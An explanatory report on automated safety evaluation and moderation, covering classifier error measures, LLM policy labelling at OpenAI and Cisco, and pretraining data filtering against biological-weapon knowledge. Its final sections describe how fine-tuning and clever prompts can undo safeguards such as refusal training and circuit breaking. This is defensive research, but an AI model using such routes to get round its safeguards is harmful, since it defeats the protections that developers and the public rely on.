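# Automating Safety Evaluation and Enforcement in AI Development and Products

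## What is automated at each stage, and how errors are counted

Automated safety evaluation and enforcement uses software to decide whether a text, an image or the behaviour of an AI system breaks a written rule, and to act on that decision. AI developers such as Anthropic and Google use it while building language models and after releasing them to the public. Social media companies such as Meta and Pinterest use it on what people post. The software ranges from a list of forbidden words to a language model that is given a whole policy document along with the case to be judged.

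Automated content moderation predates language models. Early tools included spam filters and keyword blacklists, according to the digital rights group EFF, and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known child abuse or terrorist material. Platforms have used machine-learning classifiers since about 2016, according to *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025). In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that, of the ISIS and Al Qaida content Facebook removed, AI had flagged 99% before any person saw it. In 2020, the pandemic reduced the human workforce while social media use surged, and platforms relied more on automation. Meta announced in January 2025 that language models would give a second opinion on some content, and said in March 2026 that it would deploy more advanced AI for enforcement across its apps over the next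 few years.

### Why companies automate

Volume is the plainest reason to automate, and cost is a related one. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025), an account of how the company polices its language model, describes classifiers that have to process trillions of tokens, or word fragments, of live traffic. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that labels more than a million items a day, about a hundred times what human reviewers managed, at roughly 95% lower cost per thousand labels.

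Automated moderation is also fast. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi et al., 2026) is an audit of 10.6 million labels from Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation decisions. Half of all "porn" labels arrive within 5.5 seconds of the post, while the median "threat" label, which people apply by hand, takes 10.8 days. Automation can also be more consistent, because a company can keep the same model and instructions from month to month, while its staff of reviewers changes.

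Language coverage is a weaker argument for automation. Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, according to My Startup World's *Meta supercharges support and safety with new AI tools*, but covering a language doesn't mean moderating it well. Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Finally, automation spares moderators some of the disturbing material that has damaged the mental health of many. EFF acknowledges this benefit but points out that the people who train the models face much the same material.

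### Evaluation and enforcement

Evaluation means finding out how a system behaves. Enforcement means acting on a verdict by blocking a reply, removing a post, suspending an account, reporting someone to the authorities, or refusing to release a product. One model could do both jobs, but Pinterest deliberately separates them. Each day, a language model labels a sample of what users saw, and the company uses the labels to estimate the share of views that went to forbidden material. It never uses those labels to remove posts. At Anthropic, when a live classifier detects a possible attempt to produce malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply entirely.

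A labeller that is sometimes wrong can still be used to estimate a rate, provided someone measures how often it errs and in which direction, because they can then correct the total. In enforcement, however, a wrongful suspension harms a particular person, and missing an offender elsewhere does not offset that harm.

### One rule and the machines that apply it

A *policy* is a written rule, such as a rule against credible threats of violence. Bluesky's version covers content that promotes violence or harm towards others, including threats and incitement. A *label* is a verdict on a single message, such as "violates the rule on threats", whether a person or a machine gives it. The policy's wording doesn't settle every case. "I know where you park" may be a threat from a former husband and an offer of help from a colleague. Companies therefore ask trusted experts to label a collection of messages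 carefully, and compare other labels against this *reference set*, which Pinterest calls a gold set. Pinterest uses a language model to label content under a policy only after the model's labels come close enough to the experts'.

A *classifier* is a model that assigns an item to a category, usually by giving it a score. It might give a message a score of 0.93 for "threat". The *threshold* is the score above which the system acts, so it would flag this message at a threshold of 0.90 but not at 0.95.

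In testing, engineers prompt the model to write, for example, a menacing letter to a neighbour, and a *judge*, which is another language model, classifies the answer as safe or unsafe. A *grader* may look identical to a judge, but it is used during training and its score serves as a reward, so the model shifts towards whatever scores well. The model can therefore learn from a grader's errors, whereas a judge's errors distort the test report.

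### The stages, from training data to user accounts

| Stage | Object of the check | Usual machine | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Documents from which a model will learn | Classifier | The model absorbs harmful material, or loses useful knowledge |
| Training | Answers the model gives while it is learning | Grader | The model learns the wrong habit |
| Testing | Answers to prepared or hostile prompts | Judge | Developers misjudge how safe the model is |
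| Release | Test results, set against launch conditions | Release gate, with people deciding the hard cases | An unsafe product goes out, or a safe one waits |
| Live use | Users' messages and the model's replies | Classifiers, hash matching | Somebody gets help with a crime, or an ordinary user gets a refusal |
| Accounts and posts | Published posts, and patterns in one user's behaviour | Classifiers and fixed rules, with human reviewers | Abuse stays up, or an innocent person loses a post or an account |

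Anthropic says it can change its reward models, the graders used in training, when its tests or detectors find harmful answers. Before a release, its models grade Claude's answers on subjects such as self-harm and child exploitation, and people review the grades. In one round of tests, on a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, staff concluded that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. Before launch, they built new detection methods and a way to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse. After release, classifiers check for particular harms during conversations. The company can warn accounts that show patterns of violations or, in severe cases, close them.

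Google's guidance for developers splits the testing stage between two groups. The team that builds a model runs development evaluations throughout training to see how far the model is from its launch criteria. A group outside that team runs assurance evaluations at major milestones, using tightly managed data, and gives the team only high-level findings. This separation guards against fitting the model to the test data.

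### Counting errors

A threat classifier can flag a real threat (a true positive, TP), pass a harmless message (a true negative, TN), flag a harmless message (a false positive, FP) or miss a real threat (a false negative, FN). Google's machine-learning course defines the standard measures as ratios of these four counts.

| Measure | Formula | For the rule on threats |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flagged messages that really are threats |
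| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of real threats that the classifier flags |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of harmless messages that the classifier flags |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all items | Share of all messages that the classifier sorts correctly |

Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both concern false alarms, but they have different denominators. Precision is the fraction of flagged items that are violations, and the false positive rate is the fraction of harmless items that are flagged. When violations are rare, the second denominator is very large because almost all items are harmless.

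Suppose a chatbot handles a million conversations and 0.1% of them violate the policy (the *base rate*). A classifier with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5% seems excellent by those two measures.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,945 | 994,055 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier catches 950 of the 1,000 violations, but it also flags 4,995 (0.5%) of the 999,000 harmless conversations. Its precision is 950 / 5,945, or about 16%, so roughly five in six flags are false. Counting every flag as a violation would overstate the total almost sixfold. Accuracy is a poor measure of these errors, because the classifier scores 99.5% while a program that never flagged anything would score 99.9%.

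In general, with base rate π, recall R and false positive rate F:

Precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The formula also shows that reducing false positives would raise precision far more than improving recall. Perfect recall would add only 50 true positives and lift precision to 16.7%, while cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.05%, would lift it to about 66%. Dobi and colleagues reach the same conclusion for Pinterest's measurements, noting that at a base rate of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. They therefore tune their model's instructions to keep false positives down, subject to a minimum recall.

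Laboratory results tend to hide the problem because researchers often test on balanced sets, with as many harmful items as harmless ones. On such a set, the classifier in the example would have a precision of 99.5%. *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial text-safety service, corrects for this by recalculating precision for base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The correction can reverse a ranking. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images and finds that, if 1% of images are synthetic, a single detector has a precision of 57% and a combination of several has only 13%, because the combination's false positive rate is more than nine times as high.

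Public claims about moderation are often impossible to place in this scheme. Meta told the Guardian, in a reply quoted by Harrison Dupré, that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more actual violations, but precision and recall can't be calculated from this without the human figures. A much-cited number from leaked Meta documents is also ambiguous. In EFF's wording, the company's terrorism detectors wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time", which could mean 77% of deletions or 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts. The first reading gives a precision of 23%, which is bad but believable. The second gives a false positive rate of 77%, which is harder to believe because most nonviolent Arabic posts would have been deleted.

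Even with a clear denominator, an overall error rate can hide higher rates for some groups. Google's guidance on safety filters warns that classifiers tend to wrongly flag text containing words such as "Muslim" or "gay", because abusive comments in their training data often contain them. If the overall false positive rate is 0.5%, the rate for the people these words describe may be several times that.

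### Moving the threshold

Most classifiers let their operator reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Raising the threshold usually means fewer false alarms and more misses, and lowering it does the reverse. In the table below, the middle row shows the classifier from the example, and the other two rows use invented but plausible figures for the same million conversations.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Violations missed | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision |
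|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 99% | 2% | 10 | 19,980 | 5% |
| 0.90 | 95% | 0.5% | 50 | 4,995 | 16% |
| 0.98 | 80% | 0.1% | 200 | 999 | 44% |

The best row depends on what a flag triggers. If a flag only sends the conversation to a more careful check, as in the cascades that many live systems use, the top row may be acceptable. If it closes an account, even the bottom row seems reckless, because more than half of the closures would hit innocent users. Raising the threshold usually improves precision, but according to Google's course this is not guaranteed at every step, because a stricter setting can discard more true positives than false ones.

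Bluesky's published rules apply the "self-harm" label when an outside company's image classifier returns a score of at least 0.96. To find out what such rules miss, Singh and colleagues took 336 images that carried an automated label and found the most similar unlabeled image for each. Two annotators agreed that 36 of these unlabeled images were unsafe. In 22 cases, the classifier had returned a relevant score of at least 0.55 but below the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught some of them, along with any harmless images that score in the same range. The other 14 had scored highly in a category for which Bluesky had no rule, so changing a threshold would not have helped.

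Different models can also strike different balances between false alarms and missed harms. In the benchmark *Safety-Flag* (2026), general-purpose language models wrongly flagged 33% of harmless items on average, and all four dedicated safety classifiers wrongly flagged fewer. But two of them, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of the harmful items. Some of those items may fall outside the kinds of harm these two were built to detect, so the figures are better evidence that choosing a classifier for its low false alarm rate is risky than that these two are poor classifiers.

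### Finding the errors

Precision is easy to measure because people only need to check a sample of flagged items. Recall is harder because it requires finding the unsafe items that nobody flagged, and nearly all unflagged items are harmless. Singh and colleagues measured both for Bluesky's labels. They judged 83.7% of 1,000 labelled posts to be unsafe, which is the precision. Of 1,000 posts drawn at random, they judged 27 to be unsafe, a base rate of 2.7%. Bluesky had labelled only 6 of those 27, a recall of 22%.

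Precision across Bluesky's actual mix of labels is probably higher than in the sample, which weighted nine categories equally. Every sampled "porn" label was correct, and that category accounts for about 69% of Bluesky's labels. The recall figure, 6 out of 27, comes from a small sample and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 41%. It is still hard to doubt that recall is low. All 17 unsafe posts in categories that Bluesky leaves to people, such as threats and rudeness, had gone unlabelled. At the base rate in the chatbot example, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain one violation on average, which partly explains why companies publish so few recall figures.

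Every one of these measures also assumes that somebody knows the right answer. The usual test of that assumption is to give the same items to two people separately and see how often they agree. Raw agreement flatters them when violations are rare. Imagine two reviewers who each find 20 threats among 1,000 messages but have only 10 in common. They agree on 98% of the messages, almost all of them harmless, but on only 10 of the 30 that at least one of them calls a threat. *Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

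κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each reviewer assigned labels at random, at their own usual rate. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For the two reviewers, p_e is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98, or 0.961, and kappa is only 0.49. The gap between observed agreement and kappa is smaller when violations are common. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give the example of two obstetricians who classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. One finds 30% abnormal and the other 45%, they agree on 85% of the recordings, and kappa is 0.69.

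Kappa measures agreement, not correctness, so two reviewers who misread a policy in the same way will score 1. But a low value is a sign that the reference labels may be unreliable. In the Bluesky audit, annotators agreed on 91% of 2,000 posts, with a kappa of 0.80, and kappa fell to 0.63 on the lookalike images. When annotators disagree on nearly one item in ten, a claim that a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless items depends heavily on who decided which items were harmless.

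## Turning a written policy into machine-generated labels

When two reviewers disagree about a message, one of them may have misread the rule, or the rule may not settle the case. A company that wants a language model to label millions of items has to find out which, because the model will repeat either fault at scale. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published a procedure for this in August 2023. The steps in OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) are roughly these:

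1. Policy experts write the rule.
2. They choose a small number of examples and label them under the rule. This is the reference set.
3. A language model reads the rule and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers.
4. The experts go through the mismatches, ask the model for its reasons, and work out whether it misapplied a clear rule or the rule was unclear.
5. They reword whatever was unclear and return to step 3, until they are satisfied.
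6. The model labels content at scale, or its labels become training data for a much smaller, cheaper model.

OpenAI says the loop shortens policy development from months to hours. According to The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4*, well-trained moderators at first labeled content better than GPT-4 in every area tested, though often narrowly, and lightly trained moderators did about as well as GPT-4.

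### Sorting the disagreements

Step 4 takes the most judgement. Berlin and Swanda's *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gives real examples of mismatches from their work at the networking and security company Cisco, where both people and language models labelled requests to chatbots.

| Request | Who disagreed | Cause | Sensible response |
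|---|---|---|---|
| How to download a copyrighted film for free | Three of four people did not flag it as crime | Human error: the rule lists piracy | Correct the labels |
| Whether it is normal to hear a slur, quoted from a song lyric | GPT-5.4 flagged it as hateful content, Claude Opus 4.6 did not | Model error: the rule exempts reporting on hate speech | Correct the label, perhaps add an example |
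| An article arguing that the Armenian Genocide's death toll was inflated | One of four people flagged it as hate speech | Gap: the rule does not mention genocide denial | Decide, and add a ruling |
| How people smoke meth | GPT-5.4 flagged it as crime, Opus 4.6 did not | Ambiguity: the rule exempts a similar question about software piracy, but the harm here is greater | Decide, and add a ruling |

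Careful drafting prevents some of this. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with the open-source safety organisation ROOST, recommends four parts for a policy that a model will read: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and short examples from both sides of the boundary. The guide also advises writers to avoid "generally" and "usually", state which rule wins when two conflict, and provide a route to human review for ambiguous cases.

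How long the policy should be is less settled. Early testing by OpenAI pointed to 400–600 tokens, a few hundred words, although its model could handle about 10,000 tokens. Cisco's rule on harassment alone runs to more than 300 lines. Evidence from Bluesky favours detail, at least of a certain kind. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave models either bare label descriptions or fuller versions of the platform's policy. They scored the results by F1, which combines precision and recall:

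F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Adding specific rules about what each label covers and exempts roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. The best model, Gemini 3.5, did about equally well when past moderation decisions replaced the detailed rules (0.59 with examples, 0.60 with rules), but the examples cost 2.7 times as much to process. Only 27 of the 1,000 random posts behind these scores were unsafe, so small differences between scores mean little.

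### One request, several passes

A user might ask a chatbot to write a post saying that a named senator took bribes, but offer no evidence. This could be harassment or political criticism. Cisco's first rule on harassment, from February 2025, required an identifiable real target, hostile personal intent and sustained targeting, and it exempted political criticism of public figures. The passes below illustrate how the loop might treat the request under that rule.

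On the first pass, the experts label the request as harassment because it asks for a false accusation against a real person. The model labels it as allowed and cites the exemption. Because the model's reading is defensible, the experts treat the mismatch as a fault in the rule and add to the rule that inventing a factual accusation is not criticism.

On the second pass, the model still allows the request, this time because one post is not "sustained" targeting. The experts now have to decide whether a single fabricated story is enough, which they can't settle by editing the wording alone. They decide that it is and write that down, and on the third pass the model flags the request.

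They then run the model on the whole reference set again, because the new sentences may change how it labels other examples. If it now flags a satirical sketch in which the senator accepts a sack of gold, the rule needs another exemption.

Requests like this one were Cisco's main problem with the first version. On HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, Berlin and Swanda found that the model reading the rule missed 65% of what annotators called harassment, with an F1 of 0.47. Of 26 misses, 17 were requests to fabricate defamatory material about named politicians. By version 1.5, F1 rose to 0.65 and the false positive rate fell from 1.7% to 1.2%, but the model still missed 48% of the harassment.

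Some of the remaining misses may be deliberate. Cisco's reviewers rejected edits that went beyond the category's intended scope, and elsewhere the paper counts flagging political criticism of public figures as an annotator error. When annotators want a broader rule than the rule's owner does, a low score doesn't show whose version should be used.

### Cisco's version of the loop

Cisco says it uses AI for nearly all of the loop. An expert decides what a category should mean. AI then drafts the long rule, which the company calls a constitution, labels real conversations, finds where models from different vendors disagree, and proposes edits. The expert accepts, changes or rejects the edits without labelling conversations by hand. Cisco therefore uses disagreement between models, instead of the experts' reference set, to find unclear rules. This saves a lot of labour, but it can't reveal a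 mistake that all the models share.

The headline result is that the constitutions reduce disagreement between models by up to 57 times. That figure comes from one comparison, between GPT-5.4 Mini and Opus 4.6 on whether users intended harassment, where disagreement fell from 22.9 conversations per thousand to 0.4. Part of the drop may come simply from models flagging less, since two models that flagged nothing would never disagree. Under the harassment constitution, models should flag a conversation only when every required element is unambiguously present.

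The comparison with people is more informative, since both groups read the same document. On non-violent crime, three human annotators disagreed on 301 requests per thousand, while three models disagreed on 84. The rates for harassment were much closer, at 43 for people and 38 for models. Berlin and Swanda think people can't hold such a long document in mind and fall back on intuition, which is plausible for a category as broad as non-violent crime. They have not systematically tested the AI tools that propose edits, and they acknowledge that some proposals mislead human reviewers.

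### Learning the rule from examples, or reading it

Developers train a traditional classifier on thousands of labelled examples, without giving it the policy itself. Training adjusts the classifier until its scores match the labels, so it has to infer the rule from what the violating examples have in common. If none of them resembles the senator request, its score for that request is unreliable. If the policy changes, the developers have to label new examples and train it again. But the classifier is fast and cheap to run.

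A reasoning model reads the policy together with the item to be labelled, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict, so its operator can change the rule by editing the policy. OpenAI built an internal tool of this kind, Safety Reasoner, which it also uses in live products. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company trained the tool by reinforcement fine-tuning on policy-labelling tasks, rewarding the model when its judgement matched that of human experts. In October 2025, OpenAI released two models based on the same approach, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, for anyone to download.

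The hardest test in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives a model several policies at once. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference label under every policy. The table shows the results beside F1 scores on two public datasets.

| Model | Correct under all policies | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
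|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (no labelling training) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b (no labelling training) | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

A model can score 46% overall and still be accurate on most individual policy judgments. For example, a model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies, with independent errors, would get all seven right only 48% of the time. The number of policies in OpenAI's test is not public. The smaller model's lead over gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general-purpose model, is too slight to mean much. Training produced a clearer gain of 11 to 14 percentage points over the original gpt-oss models.

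OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard reading the policy. A direct comparison a year later supports this. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier from the AI company Reflection that scores each of 14 kinds of harm without reading a policy. On users' requests, it reached an F1 of 88.8%, against 76.5% for OpenAI's 20b model and 74.7% for the 120b, both of which were given Reflection's policy. It also used about a third of the computing power.

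Reflection ran this test itself, using its own policy, and that favours a classifier trained on the policy. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model that also read the policy, scored 88.5% on requests, so reading a policy is not necessarily what lowers a model's score. But it used about five times as much computation as the classifier, and it fell further behind on the assistant's responses, scoring 80.3% against the classifier's 89.0%.

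A trained classifier can perform poorly when an organization other than its developer uses it. Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama Guard 4, Meta's safety classifier, on random Bluesky posts. Its F1 was 0.14 with its built-in categories and 0.24 when the prompt contained Bluesky's policy. Llama 4, the general model from which Meta derived Llama Guard 4, reached 0.44 with the same policy.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) adapts such a classifier to the new owner's policy without retraining it. The method adds two probes, small models that estimate whether the classifier's verdict is correct, one for "safe" verdicts and one for "unsafe". The probes learn from examples labelled under the new policy. They improved adherence to that policy for all three classifiers tested, but agreement with human annotations improved in only four of six combinations of classifier and dataset.

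### Whether the model follows the policy

A model can agree with the experts without using their policy, because its earlier training already gave it a sense of what is unsafe. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, changed the policy to distinguish models following it from models relying on their earlier training. They used 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. For each request, annotators had recorded the subject, such as self-harm or sexual content, and whether the treatment was neutral information or something more serious. From those records, the researchers could work out the right label under any policy built from the same categories.

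Thirteen models, including gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, labelled the requests under an ordinary safety policy and two altered ones. One altered policy made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. The other made any mention of a sensitive subject unsafe, so that even a request for self-harm support services would be a violation. The models should have changed more than 15% of their labels, but on average they changed about 5%. Judged against the ordinary policy's labels, they were about as accurate when given no policy as when given that policy.

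Two further experiments help explain the result. The first used a policy that made any mention of a ball sport unsafe and everything else safe. Most models applied this rule almost perfectly, so they can follow an unfamiliar definition. The second applied the same rule to the original requests, many of which were truly harmful. But here the Claude models and Cohere's Tiny Aya got 15–45% wrong, apparently because they could not label harmful material "safe".

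In the other experiment, the researchers removed the word "safety" and asked the models to choose "category 1" or "category 2" under the same definitions. The models then changed more than twice as many labels in response to the altered policies. For anyone with an unusual policy, this method can raise or lower accuracy. Under the first altered policy, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on safe and on unsafe items) rose from 57.5% to 68.1%. Under the stricter policy, when the models labelled chatbot answers instead of requests, it fell from 68.4% to 49.4%.

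The study probably understates what a careful labelling system can do. Its prompts told models not to explain their answers, whereas OpenAI's guide recommends asking for a short rationale, and most of the models date from 2024 and 2025. Cisco's results also show that a long, specific rule changes the labels newer models give. But Cisco's rules mostly narrow a familiar idea of harassment or crime, while the study's altered policies contradict familiar ideas. Models may well find rules like Cisco's much easier to apply.

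Models seem to use the facts they are given more readily than the rules. Alloula and colleagues wrote 194 English requests involving slang and events from after July 2024, which the models were unlikely to know. Explaining the unfamiliar term raised F1 by 0.06 on average, so adding a glossary to a policy can help.

A model's written reasoning is weak evidence that it followed the policy. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented material that does not reflect the policy. A better check is to run the model on the reference set once without the policy. If the score barely changes, the set contains too few cases where the policy differs from common ideas of harm, and the experts should add some.

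### How label errors pass into trained models

Random labelling mistakes harm a classifier less than consistent ones. If 500 of 10,000 training messages have the wrong label and the mistakes are random, most messages similar to any given one still have the right label, so the classifier learns roughly the right boundary. If all 500 are jokes between friends that the labelling model marked as threats, the classifier learns to label such jokes as threats, and a test set labelled by the same model would count this as correct.

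A group of language models labelled 60,361 training records for Reflection's classifier. Ovalle and colleagues found that these labels matched the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of responses, though some of the mismatches are presumably the annotators' mistakes. A larger "teacher" model learned from an earlier batch of 46,839 such records, then supplied probabilities for another 106,978. The final classifier learned from both the group's labels and the teacher's probabilities, so a consistent error in the group's labels could reach it both directly and through the teacher.

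The test has a similar weakness. Three other language models labelled the test responses by majority vote, so the classifier's F1 of 89.0% on responses measures agreement with those models' labels. Using different models for training and testing helps only if they make different mistakes, and experiments by Alloula and colleagues suggest that models from many companies apply similar standards for what is unsafe.

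The labels in a borrowed dataset reflect other people's policies as well as their mistakes. Reflection had two models check the labels in public test sets against its own policy. Both models rejected the original label on 16% of requests, and nearly nine in ten of the rejected labels were "harmful". HarmBench poses a related problem because, as Berlin and Swanda point out, it names its categories but has no written boundaries for them.

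The same risk applies when experts' verdicts supply the reward, as with Safety Reasoner, or when a model writes training examples from a set of rules, as with Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The basic safeguard is a test set that people have labelled independently, with results broken down by type of content, because an overall score could easily hide the 500 jokes.

### When qualified people disagree

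Some disagreements persist even after everyone has read the rule carefully. In Majumdar and colleagues' study, two of the researchers independently reviewed posts that two models had labelled differently and judged which label was better. Their kappa was only 0.27, compared with 0.81 for the team's labelling of the whole benchmark. A drop was likely because the selection favoured hard cases and neither researcher was a professional moderator. When one model labelled a post "rude" and the other labelled it "safe", the two researchers preferred the same label only 40% of the time.

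There are two established approaches to such cases. Prescriptive labelling asks everyone to apply one stated view, and treats disagreement as a sign that the instructions need work. Descriptive labelling asks people for their own views and keeps the differences. DICES, a dataset that Google researchers released in 2023, is a well-known example of descriptive labelling. Dozens of people rated the safety of each chatbot conversation, and the dataset records their individual ratings along with details such as age, gender and ethnicity. If one group consistently finds a kind of remark more threatening than others do but is outnumbered, a majority vote will hide the difference.

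Cisco's method is prescriptive, but even its detailed rules don't settle every case. In the company's test on real chatbot conversations, three leading models given the same constitutions disagreed 191 times. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample of these cases by hand and found most of them ambiguous. The models had relied on different provisions of the same document, and a person could resolve the disagreement only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user.

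How to handle disagreement among reviewers depends on what the label is for. Enforcement needs a single decision, so someone with authority over the policy has to make it, but labels for training and measurement can record the disagreement. If six of ten qualified reviewers call a message a threat, a majority vote gives it the same label as an explicit death threat, whereas a training target of 0.6 shows that reviewers were split. A classifier trained on such targets can give contested messages intermediate scores, and a high threshold for automatic removal would then leave them for a person to decide.

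Splitting one label into two resolves other disagreements. If a user asks for a defamatory message about a colleague and the chatbot refuses, reviewers may disagree about whether the conversation is harassment, because only the request was harmful. Cisco labels intent and content separately, so an employer can investigate the request while a consumer service ignores it.

A policy can at least state a default for cases that remain unclear. Under the sample spam policy in OpenAI's guide, the model should lower the severity of such cases by one level and seek clarification. This default favours the sender over the recipients, and a policy on threats might reasonably do the opposite.

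## Filtering training data with classifiers

Developers can start using machine-generated labels before they train a model, to filter its training data. Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, when they learn to predict the next word in a large collection of web pages, papers and books. If a classifier finds the documents that explain, say, how to make a virus spread more easily, developers can leave them out. They can instead train the finished model to refuse questions about the subject or to "unlearn" it, but both methods tend to suppress knowledge without erasing it, and people can often recover it with a clever prompt or a little further training.

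Two studies from August 2025 tested filtering by training models from scratch with and without the suspect text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed text related to biological weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study at Anthropic, removed text related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

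### How the pipeline works

O'Brien and colleagues started with 410 million web documents, plus a smaller final batch rich in scientific papers and worked instructions. Running a large model over all of that would cost too much, so they first ran a keyword search. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers that experts had picked as relevant to biological threats, and the researchers kept 6,178 of the terms. Documents containing fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the corpus, went straight into the training set.

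The second stage is a classifier built on ModernBERT, a small language model, and trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It estimates the probability that each chunk of a suspicious document contains the unwanted knowledge. If any chunk scores above the threshold, the pipeline removes the whole document. Building and running the pipeline took only 0.83% as much computation as training the model, even when the researchers applied both stages to the whole corpus.

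The threshold was 0.0105, so the filter removed a document if the classifier gave it slightly more than a 1% chance of being relevant. This removed about 5% of the final batch, whereas a threshold of 0.5 would have removed 2%. The low threshold makes sense because losing one harmless web page matters little, while a missed document may teach the model what the filter was supposed to keep from it.

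Chen and colleagues at Anthropic compared six classification methods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written policy, did best with an F1 of 0.96, but it was too expensive to run on the full corpus. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, reached 0.94. The test documents were synthetic ones written by language models. When the team added Sonnet as a second check on the real corpus, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data, the opposite of the intended effect. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, and they chose to use the small classifier alone.

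### Results of the two experiments

Both teams used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is closely related to weapons work but harmless in itself. Random guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 biology questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which they never showed the model the options together and instead checked which answer it assigned the highest probability.

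The "strong" filter in the table is the keyword list alone. The "weak" one adds the classifier for the final batch of data.

| | *Deep Ignorance*, strong filter | *Deep Ignorance*, weak filter | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 6.9 billion parameters | 6.9 billion parameters | "Medium", no figure given |
| Documents removed | 8.4% of main corpus, 9.4% of final batch | 8.4% of main corpus, 5.0% of final batch | Not published |
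| Dangerous knowledge, multiple choice | 43.0% → 35.4% | 43.0% → 34.0% | 33.7% → 30.8% |
| Dangerous knowledge, options hidden | 36.3% → 24.4% | 36.3% → 26.8% | Not tested |
| General ability | 44.9% → 43.2% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test | 44.9% → 44.8% on MMLU | No significant drop on MMLU, prose or code |
| Later fine-tuning | Resisted up to 10,000 steps | Resisted up to 10,000 steps | Not tested |

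The 33% reduction Anthropic reports is in the part of the score above chance ((33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25)). The same calculation gives multiple-choice reductions of 42% and 50% in *Deep Ignorance*, and with the options hidden, the strong filter lowers the model's score to chance. Anthropic's unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, so there was little knowledge to remove.

Neither experiment shows what happens in a much larger model, though smaller studies suggest that filtering becomes more effective with size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They hid individual medical words and phrases instead of removing whole documents. Their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the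 computation. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The 1/7,000 figure partly reflects the method, because the model was never trained to predict the hidden words. However, the filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

### What it costs to undo the filter

Fine-tuning matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those safeguards, circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a forbidden subject. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores on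 dangerous questions.

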